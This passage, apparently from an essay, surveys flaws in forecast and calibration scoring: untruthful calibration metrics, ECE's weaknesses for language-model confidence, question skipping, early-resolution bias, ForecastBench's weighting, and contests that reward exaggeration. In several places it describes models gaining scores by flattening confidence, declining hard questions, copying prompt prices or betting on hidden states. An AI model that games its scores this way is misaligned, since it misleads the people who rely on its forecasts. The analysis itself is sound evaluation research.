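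The truthfulness gap compares the honest forecaster's expected total calibration error with what a strategic forecaster can achieve. Haghtalab and colleagues show the gap with blocks of three questions: a coin toss, an event that can't happen and an event that must. The strategic forecaster says 50% for the toss. If it lands heads, the forecaster also says 50% for the impossible event, and if it lands tails, for the certain one. Every block then contributes one success and one failure at 50%, so the strategic forecaster's record is always perfectly calibrated, while the honest forecaster's total error grows like √T. They show a larger gap for ECE, where on some sequences the honest total grows in proportion to T while a strategic forecaster's is zero.

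The incentive also exists outside these contrived sequences. Smooth calibration error avoids sharp bin edges by using weights that change gradually with the reported probability. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, for any T independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the total error from honest forecasting grows like √T, while some other strategy keeps it to a power of log T, which is far smaller when T is large.

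One fix is the Subsampled Smooth Calibration Error, which computes the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the questions, where each question has an even chance of inclusion, and averages over all subsets. A strategic forecaster can't tell which past errors will count, so it can't cancel them precisely. The measure is provably complete, sound and truthful up to a constant factor, even when outcomes depend on earlier ones. So an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable. Misreporting may still lower the expected error, but only by up to that factor, however many questions there are.

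### Forecasts that people act on

People use forecasts to make decisions, but a low value of the 2024 measure guarantees nothing about how those decisions turn out. Suppose someone carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above a personal threshold. Their regret is how much better they would have done with the best single forecast, repeated every day. Qiao and Zhao call a calibration measure decision-theoretic if a low value guarantees low regret for everyone who acts on the forecasts, whatever their threshold.

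"Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures" proves that a complete decision-theoretic measure can't be even approximately truthful. The proof uses a sequence in which the true probability starts at 50%, then rises slightly after each event that happens and falls slightly after each one that doesn't, with each move half the size of the last. If the outcomes begin yes, no, yes, the probabilities might be 50%, 50.5%, 50.25% and then 50.375%. By the end, there is a threshold such that every event with a probability below it happened and every event with a probability above it didn't. Someone who used honest forecasts and acted only when they were above that threshold would have been wrong every time. A decision-theoretic measure must therefore assign the honest forecaster an error proportional to the number of events, T. Forecasting 50% every time hides the small differences in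 probability, so the error grows only as fast as it would for ordinary coin tosses, typically in proportion to √T.

A second example uses U-calibration, an existing measure equal to the worst regret over all bounded proper scoring rules. Half the events have a 20% chance and half have an 80% chance. The error of honest reports grows like √T, because a little bad luck can put the observed frequency on the wrong side of someone's threshold. Reporting 40% and 60% instead leaves a wide margin for luck, and the expected error becomes almost zero. But users are worse off, because someone with a threshold of 30% now acts on events that have only a 20% chance. This doesn't count as regret, because the best unchanging forecast, about 50%, would have led them to act on those events too.

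The impossibility proof needs probabilities set with unlimited precision, which real events rarely have. Qiao and Zhao therefore also consider a setting in which random noise of size c blurs each true probability before the forecaster sees it. For this setting they propose subsampled step calibration:

1. Choose a random subset of the questions.
2. For a given threshold, add up outcome minus report over all reports at or below it.
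3. Take the largest absolute total over all thresholds.
4. Average over the random subsets.

This measure is complete, sound and decision-theoretic. With the noise, honest reporting comes within a factor of about √(log(1/c)) of the best strategy, plus a term that grows only as a power of the logarithm of T/c. If the outcomes are independent with fixed probabilities, the noise is unnecessary and the factor is constant.

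### A perfectly truthful measure

Hartline, Hu and Wu studied a setting where the forecaster submits all its reports before learning any outcome, and the outcomes are independent. This resembles an ordinary test set. They found a calibration measure for this setting under which no strategy scores better than honest reporting.

The averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) divides the reports into those below a cut q and those at or above it. In each bin, it adds up report minus outcome and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides the result by T², and averages this over all values of q from 0 to 1.

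The proof uses the fact that the variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances. The expected ATB therefore splits into two parts. The first is the same formula with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes, and it is zero for an honest forecaster. The second is the sum of p(1 − p) over all questions, divided by T². This second part comes purely from chance and stays the same however the reports divide the questions into bins. Ordinary ECE lacks this property even if we square its gaps, because dividing by the size of each bin makes the chance part larger when there are more bins, which gave the forecaster who always said 50% its advantage.

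A developer who wants to keep something close to ordinary ECE can square the gaps and put the same number of reports in every bin. Hartline and colleagues prove that this version is truthful too.

For a calibrated forecaster facing randomly drawn questions, the expected ATB equals the expected Brier score divided by T. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, that is 0.00017 for the honest forecaster and 0.00025 for the one who always says 50%, so the better-informed forecaster now gets the better score.

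The theorem only covers independent questions, however, and the conclave questions aren't independent because only one cardinal can become pope. ATB ranks the forecasts wrongly there. The forecast of 1% for everyone gets an error of exactly zero whoever wins, while the front-runner forecast always gets more than zero. Sets of questions about one election or one market have the same problem.

Lu and colleagues extended the method to questions with several possible answers. A common shortcut is to check only the model's confidence in its highest-ranked answer. They show that this isn't truthful, even with a truthful yes-or-no measure, because the model can change which answer it ranks highest and so change the event it is scored on. An honest confidence of q adds q(1 − q) to the luck term, and this amount is smaller for an unlikely answer than for one with a 50% chance. Their correction adds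 a small penalty for each wrong answer, which turns q(1 − q) into 1 − q². The model then does best by choosing the most likely answer and reporting its true probability. RLCR's extra point for a right answer had the same effect on the Brier score.

### No exact solution for sequences

That left open whether a perfectly truthful measure could exist when the forecaster sees outcomes along the way. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, August 2026) proved that no complete and sound measure is exactly truthful in that setting, even if the outcomes are independent. Pahan Dewasurendra independently proved closely related results in the same year.

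The simplest case is a measure that ignores the order of the questions. Suppose n coin tosses come first, followed by n events that are certain to happen. With probability 1/2ⁿ, every toss comes up tails. An honest forecaster's record then shows n reports of 50% with no successes, which looks very badly calibrated. If the forecaster also says 50% for the certain events, the record shows n successes in 2n reports of 50%, which looks perfectly calibrated. For large enough n, any measure that distinguishes good calibration from bad will assign a lower error to the second record. So a forecaster who misreports only after n tails has a lower expected error than one who is always honest.

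For measures that depend on order, Gokul and colleagues turn a calibrated record into a miscalibrated one by changing one question at a time. The expected error must rise at some step, and they construct a sequence in which the forecaster faces the choice at that step and the dishonest report has the lower expected error.

The guaranteed gain is tiny because it depends on a very rare run of luck. In the coin-toss version of the general proof, it is at least 2^(2 − T)/T times the difference in expected error between the two records, where T is the number of questions. For 100 questions, that factor is about 3 in 10³². The theorem guarantees no more than this, but some measures, such as ECE, are far easier to exploit.

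Gokul and colleagues also show how to construct a nearly truthful measure. They take a suitable measure such as smooth calibration error, subtract a small allowance for luck, replace negative results with zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. The allowance and the multiple both shrink as T grows. The honest forecaster's expected error is then at most 1 + δ times the lowest achievable, where δ falls almost exponentially in T, whereas the 2024 result guaranteed only some constant factor.

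### What a low ECE is evidence of

A low expected calibration error (ECE) means that a model's average confidence was close to its accuracy within each bin. This could happen because the model reported its beliefs, because it gave every answer the same confidence, or because someone adjusted the numbers afterwards. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.380 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Isotonic regression, which maps stated confidences to observed success rates without reversing their order, reduced the ECE to 0.014. The adjustment made the numbers more useful but did not make the model's own reports more honest.

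Easy tests can also produce a low ECE. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model's unadjusted confidence had an ECE of 0.014. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* acknowledges that when accuracy is high, a model that always states high confidence can get a deceptively low ECE. The paper still reports ECE because the metric is a standard baseline.

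A falling ECE during training is ambiguous for the same reason. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECE fell under RLCR while AUROC did not improve, so confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. The model had shifted its reports among a few frequently used values until the average was about right. The large calibration errors that standard GRPO produced in the previous section are good evidence of a fault, because they were far larger than luck would explain and a model that reports accurate beliefs is unlikely to get a high ECE on a large test.

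The choice of bins can even reverse a comparison. Lu and colleagues tested many versions of a small image classifier. When they increased the number of bins from 5 to 2,000, the relationship between calibration error and predictive quality changed direction under the standard measure but not under their truthful measures.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not show that a model acts on its uncertainty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on three question sets. The models' ECE stayed stable, but the models did not use their stated confidence to decide when to abstain.

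These weaknesses matter more if developers start competing on calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. They want every leaderboard to add a calibration column. If that column were ECE, a model could rank higher by varying its confidence less. They acknowledge that ECE, unlike the Brier score, isn't proper.

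Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score and the log score alongside calibration. ECE is much more informative when a paper also reports AUROC and the results of a constant forecast at the model's overall accuracy. The paper should also give the number of questions and bins, because they determine how much error chance alone would cause. In the example with 1,000 questions and ten bins, a forecaster who knew every true probability would have an ECE of about 0.03, so a model with an ECE of 0.01 would not be better calibrated than that forecaster.

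## Choosing, timing and weighting the questions

Leaderboards usually rank forecasters by an average score. Even under a proper rule such as the Brier score, that average depends on which questions go into it and how much each one counts. Forecasters who control either can improve their average without forecasting better.

### Skipping the uncertain questions

Suppose a forecaster knows that fifty events each have a 10% chance of happening and another fifty each have a 40% chance. If it reports those probabilities honestly, its expected Brier loss on an event with probability p is p(1 − p). That is 0.09 for each of the first fifty and 0.24 for each of the rest, so its expected average loss is 0.165. If it skips the second fifty, the average falls to 0.09.

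In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen prove the general rule that answering a question worsens the expected average whenever p(1 − p) is above the current average. At an average of 0.15, this applies to every belief between about 18% and 82%. A report between 39% and 61% makes that average worse whatever happens, because even the better outcome adds a loss of more than 0.15.

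The range of probabilities a forecaster should skip widens as its average score improves. At an average of 0.09, it should skip questions where its belief is between 10% and 90%, and at 0.05, those where its belief is between about 5% and 95%. It gets the lowest expected average by answering only the question it is most certain about.

Every report in this strategy is honest, so a proper scoring rule does not prevent it. The forecaster doesn't have to plan it, either. If one version of a language model declines difficult questions and another answers everything, the first may well have the better average score on the questions it answered, and a developer who selects on that average will keep that version.

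### What the repairs still reward

One repair is to count a skipped question as zero and rank forecasters by their total. This works with the Baseline score on Metaculus, where a forecast of 50% earns 0 and an honest forecaster never expects less than that. It fails with the raw Brier loss, where zero is a perfect score. Under the Baseline score, an honest forecaster earns about 3 points on average with a belief of 60%, 28 with 80%, and 71 with 95%. Forecasters no longer gain by skipping questions, but one question at 95% is worth about as much as 24 at 60%, so the total rewards answering many easy questions. In 2021, Metaculus used an older points system that mixed a Baseline-like score with a comparison to other forecasters. One of the two researchers, who ranked in the site's top 50, thought that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median on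 every question.

Scoring forecasters relative to one another removes the advantage of choosing easy questions, since everyone does well on them. BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, defends relative scores for this reason, saying they encourage people to forecast where they think they can improve on the crowd.

However, it matters whether the platform adds up the relative scores or averages them. Suppose the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows that the event won't happen. Saying 0% improves on the crowd's Brier loss by only 0.0025, or 0.005 if the platform sums over both outcomes. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters average improvements of more than 0.05, so correcting the crowd would lower their average, even on a question as important as whether a dam will fail. If the platform adds up the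 scores, the correction slightly raises their total. But a forecaster who expects to do worse than the others on a question should still skip it, because a skipped question counts as zero.

Forecasters can also gain by copying others when their scores are relative. Suppose three people forecast 20%, 50% and 80%. Whether or not the event happens, their Brier losses average 0.31, while someone who copies their average forecast of 50% loses 0.25. The copier gains 0.06 without knowing anything about the question. Metaculus's Peer score can reward copying in this way because it compares each forecaster with the average of the individual scores. BenRoesch's claim that copying the crowd gains nothing holds if the platform instead compares each forecaster with the crowd's own forecast. Metaculus limits the problem by hiding the community's forecast at the start of many tournament questions.

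A relative score also improves when other forecasters do worse. A forecaster could open puppet accounts and use them to make bad forecasts on questions that few other people answer.

Requiring an answer to every question removes the choice. This is a heavy demand on human volunteers, though not on programs, and BenRoesch considers getting people to forecast at all a much bigger problem than their choice of questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark on which language models and people forecast real events, requires models to answer at least 95% of the questions and fills in 50% for any they miss. A forecast of 50% always loses 0.25, which is the most an honest forecaster can expect to lose on a question, so skipping never improves an honest forecaster's expected score. Sempere and Lawsen suggest filling the gaps with the community median, which is more lenient, but a forecaster who skips everything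 then gets the crowd's score.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Even ForecastBench can't give every forecaster the same questions, because a model released in 2026 can't forecast the events of 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that they therefore replaced the raw Brier score in 2025. They now subtract an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's loss.

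For questions that ForecastBench generates from datasets, the estimate comes from a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each loss as the sum of a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. Suppose model A loses 0.20 on question 1 and 0.10 on question 2, while model B loses 0.12 on question 2 and 0.04 on question 3. B has the better raw average, 0.08 against 0.15. But A did better by 0.02 on the only question they both answered, so the adjustment ranks A first and treats question 1 as hard and question 3 as easy. This assumes A's advantage would have been the same on the other two questions. If forecasters could choose their questions, they would still gain by picking those where their advantage was largest.

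For questions taken from prediction markets, the difficulty is the Brier loss of the market price on the day forecasts are due. A forecaster who matched that price would get an adjusted score of zero. On one of the benchmark's two leaderboards, the prompt includes an earlier price, and Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied it. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices.

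Copying the price in the prompt is hard to beat. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compared 527 entries with the prices in their prompts. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. The adjustment solves the problem of unequal questions, but a system can still score respectably by copying the price.

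Dominus also found that the adjustment favors some questions over others. Entries did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, and the difference between the most and least certain groups of questions was 0.035. That is twice the margin by which the superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) beat the market. Among the 90 strongest entries the difference was only 0.013, and reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match everyone else's changed their score by less than 0.001. So the flaw hardly affects the comparison between superforecasters and everyone else, but it would matter if entrants could pick their own questions.

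### Questions that can end early

Some questions, such as Metaculus's example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the deadline. If a platform lets people update their forecasts and averages their scores over the days the question was open, an early Yes gives the first forecasts more weight than a late No does.

Suppose a question runs for two months. A forecaster believes there is a 20% chance that the event happens at the end of the first month, which would close the question. If it doesn't happen then, it can't happen at all, so the forecaster will report 0% throughout the second month. Let r be the report in the first month. If the event happens, the average Brier loss is (1 − r)², because the first month was the question's whole life. If it doesn't, the average is r²/2, because a perfect second month dilutes the first. The expected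 loss is

0.2(1 − r)² + 0.8 × r²/2,

which is lowest at r = 1/3. The forecaster should report 33% while believing 20%.

Metaculus fixes this with what it calls score truncation. It always averages over the question's scheduled life and scores days after an early resolution as zero. In the example, the first month then has a weight of one half whatever happens, and the expected loss becomes half of 0.2(1 − r)² + 0.8r², which is lowest at r = 20%.

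| Report in the first month | Expected loss, averaged over open days | Expected loss, with truncation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the belief) | 0.144 | 0.080 |
| 33% | 0.133 | 0.089 |

Metaculus explains the principle by treating each day as a separate question. The score stays proper if every day's weight is fixed in advance, but not if an early resolution adds weight to the days before it. Truncation gives people small scores for being right early, which confuses new users.

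Metaculus later had to remove a related fault, caused by its 50% bonus for the final forecast on a question, which applied only if the question closed before it resolved. If a question could resolve early only as Yes, this rule gave extra weight to a No and so favored forecasts that were too low. Rewarding early or late forecasts isn't a problem in itself. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments*, a 2020 proposal to change Cultivate Labs' accuracy score, argues that an accurate forecast is worth more the earlier it comes. A platform can give early days more weight, as long as it sets the weights before anyone knows when the question will end.

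### The rule at Good Judgment Open

Sempere and Lawsen proved in 2021 that the rule then used by Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and other Cultivate Labs platforms was improper for this reason. Those sites averaged the Brier score over time and multiplied it by the forecaster's participation rate, the share of the question's life during which they had an active forecast. If a question scheduled for 100 days ended after 10, someone with an active forecast on all 10 days got a participation rate of 100%. A rate of 10%, based on the scheduled length, would have kept the rule proper.

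The distortion can be huge. In their main example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark of a one-year question and no chance afterwards. The best report for the first two weeks is 74%. In cases like this,

best odds = belief odds ÷ the early period's share of the scheduled time.

Here, dividing the belief odds of 1 to 9 by the share of 2/52 gives odds of 26 to 9. For a 1% belief about the first day of a two-year question, the paper gives a best report of 99.86%. This is an arithmetic error, because the same method gives 88%, which is still far above the 1% belief.

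Most questions aren't so lopsided. If an event has a 60% chance of happening by the halfway point and none after that, the best early report is 75%, which has an expected loss of 0.150, compared with 0.168 for reporting 60%. Under the ordinary Brier score, the same exaggeration would raise the expected loss from 0.24 to 0.26.

The paper gives one possible example of forecasters responding to this incentive. On a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, the crowd's probabilities were too high at the start, as you would expect if they were responding to it. The researchers don't think anyone did this deliberately. A single question is weak evidence in any case, because the crowd may just have overestimated the risk.

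The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, partly by extremizing its combined forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest that if the tournament's rule rewarded exaggeration, some of the apparent benefit of extremizing may have come from the rule. They guess that the effect was small. The project's superforecasters were reportedly 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team, far more than the 10% to 20% that an improper rule might explain.

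Good Judgment told them it already knew about the flaw. It had pointed out the problem to IARPA during the tournament, but other participants voted against correcting it. The company's in-house platform for superforecasters had a proper rule by 2021. It is unclear whether the public site has since changed its rule.

Truncation can't help with forecasters who care less about points they will receive years from now. A forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell commented that a question about antitrust lawsuits would earn them a lot of points if it resolved Yes, but could probably resolve No only in five years, when they would no longer care about their score.

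### When the developer or the benchmark chooses

In the cases so far, the forecaster chose the questions. A language model taking a fixed test usually can't, because it has to answer every question it is given. Someone else chose those questions, and the consequences depend on how they chose them.

If a benchmark picks its questions without regard to the outcomes or the model's answers, honest reporting stays optimal on each question. The choice of questions can still determine which model ranks first, because one may be good at forecasting elections and another at forecasting share prices. A developer can exploit this by running a model on several benchmarks and publishing only the best result, even if the model reports honestly.

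Choosing questions by outcome is worse because it changes the best report. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 questions about whether an event will happen within ten years, where each event has a 3% chance of happening per year. After one year, about 30 questions have resolved, all of them Yes. If the researcher builds a test from the resolved questions, the best report on every one is 100%, although the honest ten-year probability was about 26%. This is the early-resolution problem, except that late outcomes now have no weight. Training a model on such questions would push its reports up even if it didn't know how the researcher built the test, and so would selecting versions of the model by their scores on them.

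Paleka and colleagues found this in backtests, which ask models about past events that the models supposedly don't know about. At least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues, had resolved early in this way. The bias can also favor No. In a backtest run in 2025, the answer to whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 had to be No, because she would not have reached that age until 2026. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the researcher could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test. ForecastBench (2025) instead scored unresolved market questions against the crowd's current forecast until the outcome was known. This keeps questions that resolve slowly in the average, but it rewards agreeing with the crowd in the meantime.

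A model can also gain by misreporting if a test chooses later questions based on earlier answers. Suppose a model believes 55%, and any report above 50% leads to a follow-up question that is a coin toss, while a lower report leads to one with an obvious answer. Reporting 49% raises the expected loss on the first question by only 0.0036 and lowers it on the second by 0.25. Ling and Manek, in *Scoring Rules for Adaptive Multi-stage Questions*, show that ordinary proper rules can encourage dishonesty in such tests, and they propose rules that score the whole sequence jointly to make honesty optimal again.

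### Coin flips and rare events

Even when all forecasters answer the same questions, chosen fairly and in advance, the average score gives some questions far more influence than others. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. Someone who knows only these base rates loses 0.25 on each coin flip and 0.0475 on each rare event. The table compares that person with two better-informed forecasters. One predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the coin flips. The other knows only the base rate for the rare events but can tell which coin flips have an 82% chance and which have an 18% chance, which cuts the loss on each of those to 0.15. The log loss is the log score with the sign reversed, so lower is better in both columns.

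| Forecaster | Average Brier loss | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.149 | 0.446 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.125 | 0.347 |
| Partly informed on coin flips | 0.099 | 0.338 |

The forecaster who is partly informed on the coin flips does clearly better under the Brier score. Even perfect skill on the rare events could not have changed that, because it could gain only 0.0475 per question. The two forecasters nearly tie under the log score, which penalizes surprises more heavily.

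Neither ranking is wrong, but if the rare events are wars or dam failures, the forecaster that foresees them is probably more useful, and a developer who selects models by average Brier score will discard it. The score also gets only slightly worse if a model starts ignoring rare events. Forecasting 0% on all fifty questions has an expected loss of 0.05 per question, compared with 0.0475 for the honest 5%.

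Adjusting for difficulty doesn't help here, because it subtracts the same amount from everyone's loss on a given question. The differences between forecasters who answered the same questions don't change. A benchmark can safely give rare events more weight if it sets the weights in advance. In this test, each rare event would need a weight of about 5 for the two halves to count equally. But only two or three of the fifty rare events would normally happen, so luck would then affect the ranking much more. Reporting the two halves separately avoids having to choose a weight. Metaculus also uses fixed weights, but usually to keep one surprise from counting many times over when tournament questions are highly correlated.

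### What ForecastBench asks

The benchmark ForecastBench shows how much these choices matter. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 questions from the original ForecastBench paper. Just over half, 3,220, came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and unrest. Polymarket supplied 914, of which 468 were about sports, and Metaculus supplied 722. The questions drawn from datasets such as ACLED follow a few templates. A typical one is whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given 30 days than its average over the past year. A model that works out how often such counts rise has an advantage on thousands of questions, even if it doesn't understand the politics of the countries involved.

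That breakdown describes the question pool, which no longer determines the weights. Each round now has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions, and the overall score is the plain average of the two types' scores, so individual questions can have very unequal weights. In August 2026, according to Dominus, the superforecasters had 521 resolved dataset questions and 57 resolved market questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much as a dataset question. About half of the benchmark's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 1. Like the rare events in the previous example, these questions leave little room for anyone to score better than the market.

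In 2025, besides adding the difficulty adjustment, Bastani and colleagues split the leaderboard in two, with one for models without tools or market prices and one that allows any enhancement. They also began waiting 50 days before listing a new model, because shorter records proved unreliable. In March 2026 the benchmark adopted a new headline number, the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so that always saying 50% gives 50 and perfect foresight gives 100. They first described it as strictly proper. A reader objected that on a single question it reduces to the absolute error, which is the naive rule from the first section, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, conceded the mistake. The index still ranks models in the same order as the Brier score. Over hundreds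 of independent questions the incentive to exaggerate is also tiny, because the average loss varies so little that the square root is almost a straight line over that range.

A more practical drawback is that a forecaster's index can change when their adjusted score hasn't. To turn an adjusted score into an index, ForecastBench first adds back the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool. Dominus calculates that this average rose by 37% between April and August 2026. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 over those months, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024 and their adjusted score hadn't changed. Anyone comparing the two index values would have concluded that the superforecasters had got worse.

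In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a new round of superforecasts and updated dataset questions for the fall. Both respond to complaints in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an obvious interest in the result. Good Judgment objected that the people and the models had answered entirely different questions, and that the resolved questions leaned toward short horizons and dataset templates. Bastani and colleagues had already acknowledged the first point. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so they were compared only through other models that had answered some of each group's questions. A new human round on the same questions as current models would allow a direct comparison.

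## Why rankings and prizes reward extreme forecasts

Giving all forecasters the same questions makes their scores comparable, but an honest report may still not give a forecaster the best chance of finishing first. Suppose two forecasters predict one event, and the one with the better score wins a prize. One reports 70%, and the other believes the probability is 60%. If the second forecaster reports 60%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by her own estimate she has a 40% chance. Any report above 70% wins if the event happens, which raises her chance to 60%. This is true under both the Brier score and the log score, because each gives the higher report a better score if the event happens and a worse one if it doesn't.

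Usually the forecaster has to guess what the rival will report. With belief p and report r, the chance of winning is p times the chance that the rival reports less than r, plus (1 − p) times the chance that the rival reports more. If the rival is equally likely to report any probability from 0% to 100%, the chance of winning is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). This is the same as the expected score under the naive rule from the first section, so the best report is again 0% or 100%.

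Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, worked out what happens when two forecasters both think this way. One knows the true odds, and the other has no information and believes 50%. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the informed forecaster claims certainty in the more likely outcome, and the uninformed one claims certainty in an outcome chosen by coin toss. If the true odds are 70 to 30, the informed forecaster wins 60% of the time and the uninformed one 40%. If the uninformed forecaster honestly reported 50%, it would win only 30% of the time. Against nine uninformed rivals who all guess this way, the informed forecaster wins 14% of the time.

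### The best total takes the prize

Most contests have many questions, and the prize goes to the contestant with the best total score. Under a proper rule, honest reports still give the best total on average, but the chance of winning also depends on how much a contestant's total can vary and how high a total it takes to win.

Suppose an honest contestant's total score follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Exaggerating every report lowers the mean to −0.2 but widens the spread. Moderating every report also lowers the mean to −0.2, but it narrows the spread.

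| Reports | Mean total | Standard deviation | Chance of beating a rival total of 2 | Chance of beating a rival total of −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 1 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Exaggerated | −0.2 | 1.5 | 7.1% | 88.5% |
| Moderated | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1% | 99.5% |

A contestant who is behind triples its chance of winning by exaggerating its forecasts, and one who is far ahead slightly improves its chance by moderating them. Monroe and colleagues compare this to sport, where a losing team tries long shots and a leading team slows down the game. In a large field, even a good forecaster is usually behind in this sense, because it has to beat the luckiest of its rivals.

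A contestant has another reason to misreport when its rivals agree. Suppose a contest has ten independent events, each with an 80% chance, and 19 contestants report 80% on all of them. A twentieth who does the same ties with everyone and has a 5% chance of the prize. If it reports 90% on every question instead, it gets the best Brier total whenever nine or ten of the events happen, which is 38% of the time, even though its expected loss is 0.17 per question, compared with 0.16 for the others. Reporting 70% would win if seven or fewer events happen, which is 32% of the time, so the advantage in this example comes from differing from the other contestants.

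More questions make large misreports less attractive. With 100 such events, a forecast of 90% wins only 8% of the time. But a forecast of 85% wins 27% of the time, so honesty still isn't the best strategy.

### Betting on a hidden coin

Questions about the real world often share causes, which makes the problem worse. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden fair coin that determines the bias of a long series of other coin flips. Each flip has a 2/3 chance of heads if the hidden coin lands heads and a 1/3 chance if it lands tails. An honest forecaster, who can't see the hidden coin, reports 50% for every flip. Two others bet on the hidden coin, one by always reporting 67% and the other by always reporting 33%. The table shows their expected log scores per flip.

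| Forecaster | Hidden coin lands heads | Hidden coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Reports 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Reports 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The calibrated forecaster has the best average score, but whichever way the hidden coin lands, one of the other two has a better expected score. The calibrated forecaster wins only if the flips come out nearly even, which has a probability of about 14% with ten flips and 4% with 100. Because every question here depends on the same hidden coin, adding questions makes it more likely that one of the other two will win, whereas extra questions usually help to separate skill from luck.

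A presidential election can act as the hidden coin. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that has to forecast 2025 events in September 2024, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. An honest forecaster estimates the probability under each possible winner and averages the two, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. Suppose an event has a 90% chance under one candidate and a 20% chance under the other, and the election is a toss-up. The honest report is 55%, with an expected Brier loss of 0.25. A forecaster who assumes that the first candidate will win reports 90%, which has an expected loss of 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.65 if the other does. The average is 0.37, much worse than the honest forecaster's. But if a test includes dozens of questions that depend on the election in this way, the forecaster who gambles has about an even chance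 of beating every honest one by a wide margin.

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster trying only to come first could bet on whichever election result would make later events more predictable, even if that result is less likely. If the result happened, the forecaster would score better on questions about those later events.

### Leaderboards that pick the luckiest bias

A leaderboard can favor such bets even if no model or developer intends to make them. Suppose a developer tests twenty models on questions that depend on one hidden coin. Sixteen are calibrated, but two lean toward heads and two toward tails, perhaps because of quirks in their training data. Whichever way the coin lands, a leaning model will probably come first, with a log score of about −0.64. If the developer adopts that model, its expected score on the next test, which uses a new hidden coin, is −0.75. The developer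 has picked a worse forecaster than the sixteen calibrated models and overestimated its score by 0.11 per question.

Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse. They warn that the top model on a forecasting benchmark may rank first because it is systematically overconfident, and that its score probably overstates its ability. They say it's unclear whether current language models behave this way. Betting on a hidden state helps a model only if it sticks to that bet on every related question, and the models they tested earlier often contradicted themselves across questions.

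Larger question sets don't solve the problem, because an event like the COVID-19 pandemic affects almost every question about its period. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing models over several separate periods instead. The forecast date has to change with each period, so that a given election is uncertain in only one of them. They also suggest borrowing from finance, where investors judge a fund by how much its returns vary as well as by their average.

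Separate periods greatly reduce a single gambler's chance of winning. With ten hidden coins and many flips for each, a model that always bets must guess at least eight coins correctly to beat the calibrated forecaster, and it has a 5.5% chance of doing so. But if a leaderboard includes twenty such models betting independently, the chance that at least one beats the calibrated forecaster is about two in three.

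### People who played to win

Human contestants have described doing this on purpose. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, whose aim was to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than to make each answer as accurate as possible. The winner divided the probability that a set of predictions would be accurate by the number of competitors likely to make similar ones. The same reasoning applies to the twentieth contestant in the earlier example, who did better by reporting 90% or even 70% than by joining the crowd at 80%. The winner of the 2017 basketball contest in the first section reasoned similarly.

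These accounts show that some people respond to the incentive, but not how well the strategy works. Interviewers talk to winners, but usually not to contestants who gambled and finished near the bottom. Measuring the benefit would require knowing every entrant's strategy. The theory goes back to 2007, when Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed that forecasters who want to maximize their chance of winning should exaggerate.

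### Squared totals at Metaculus

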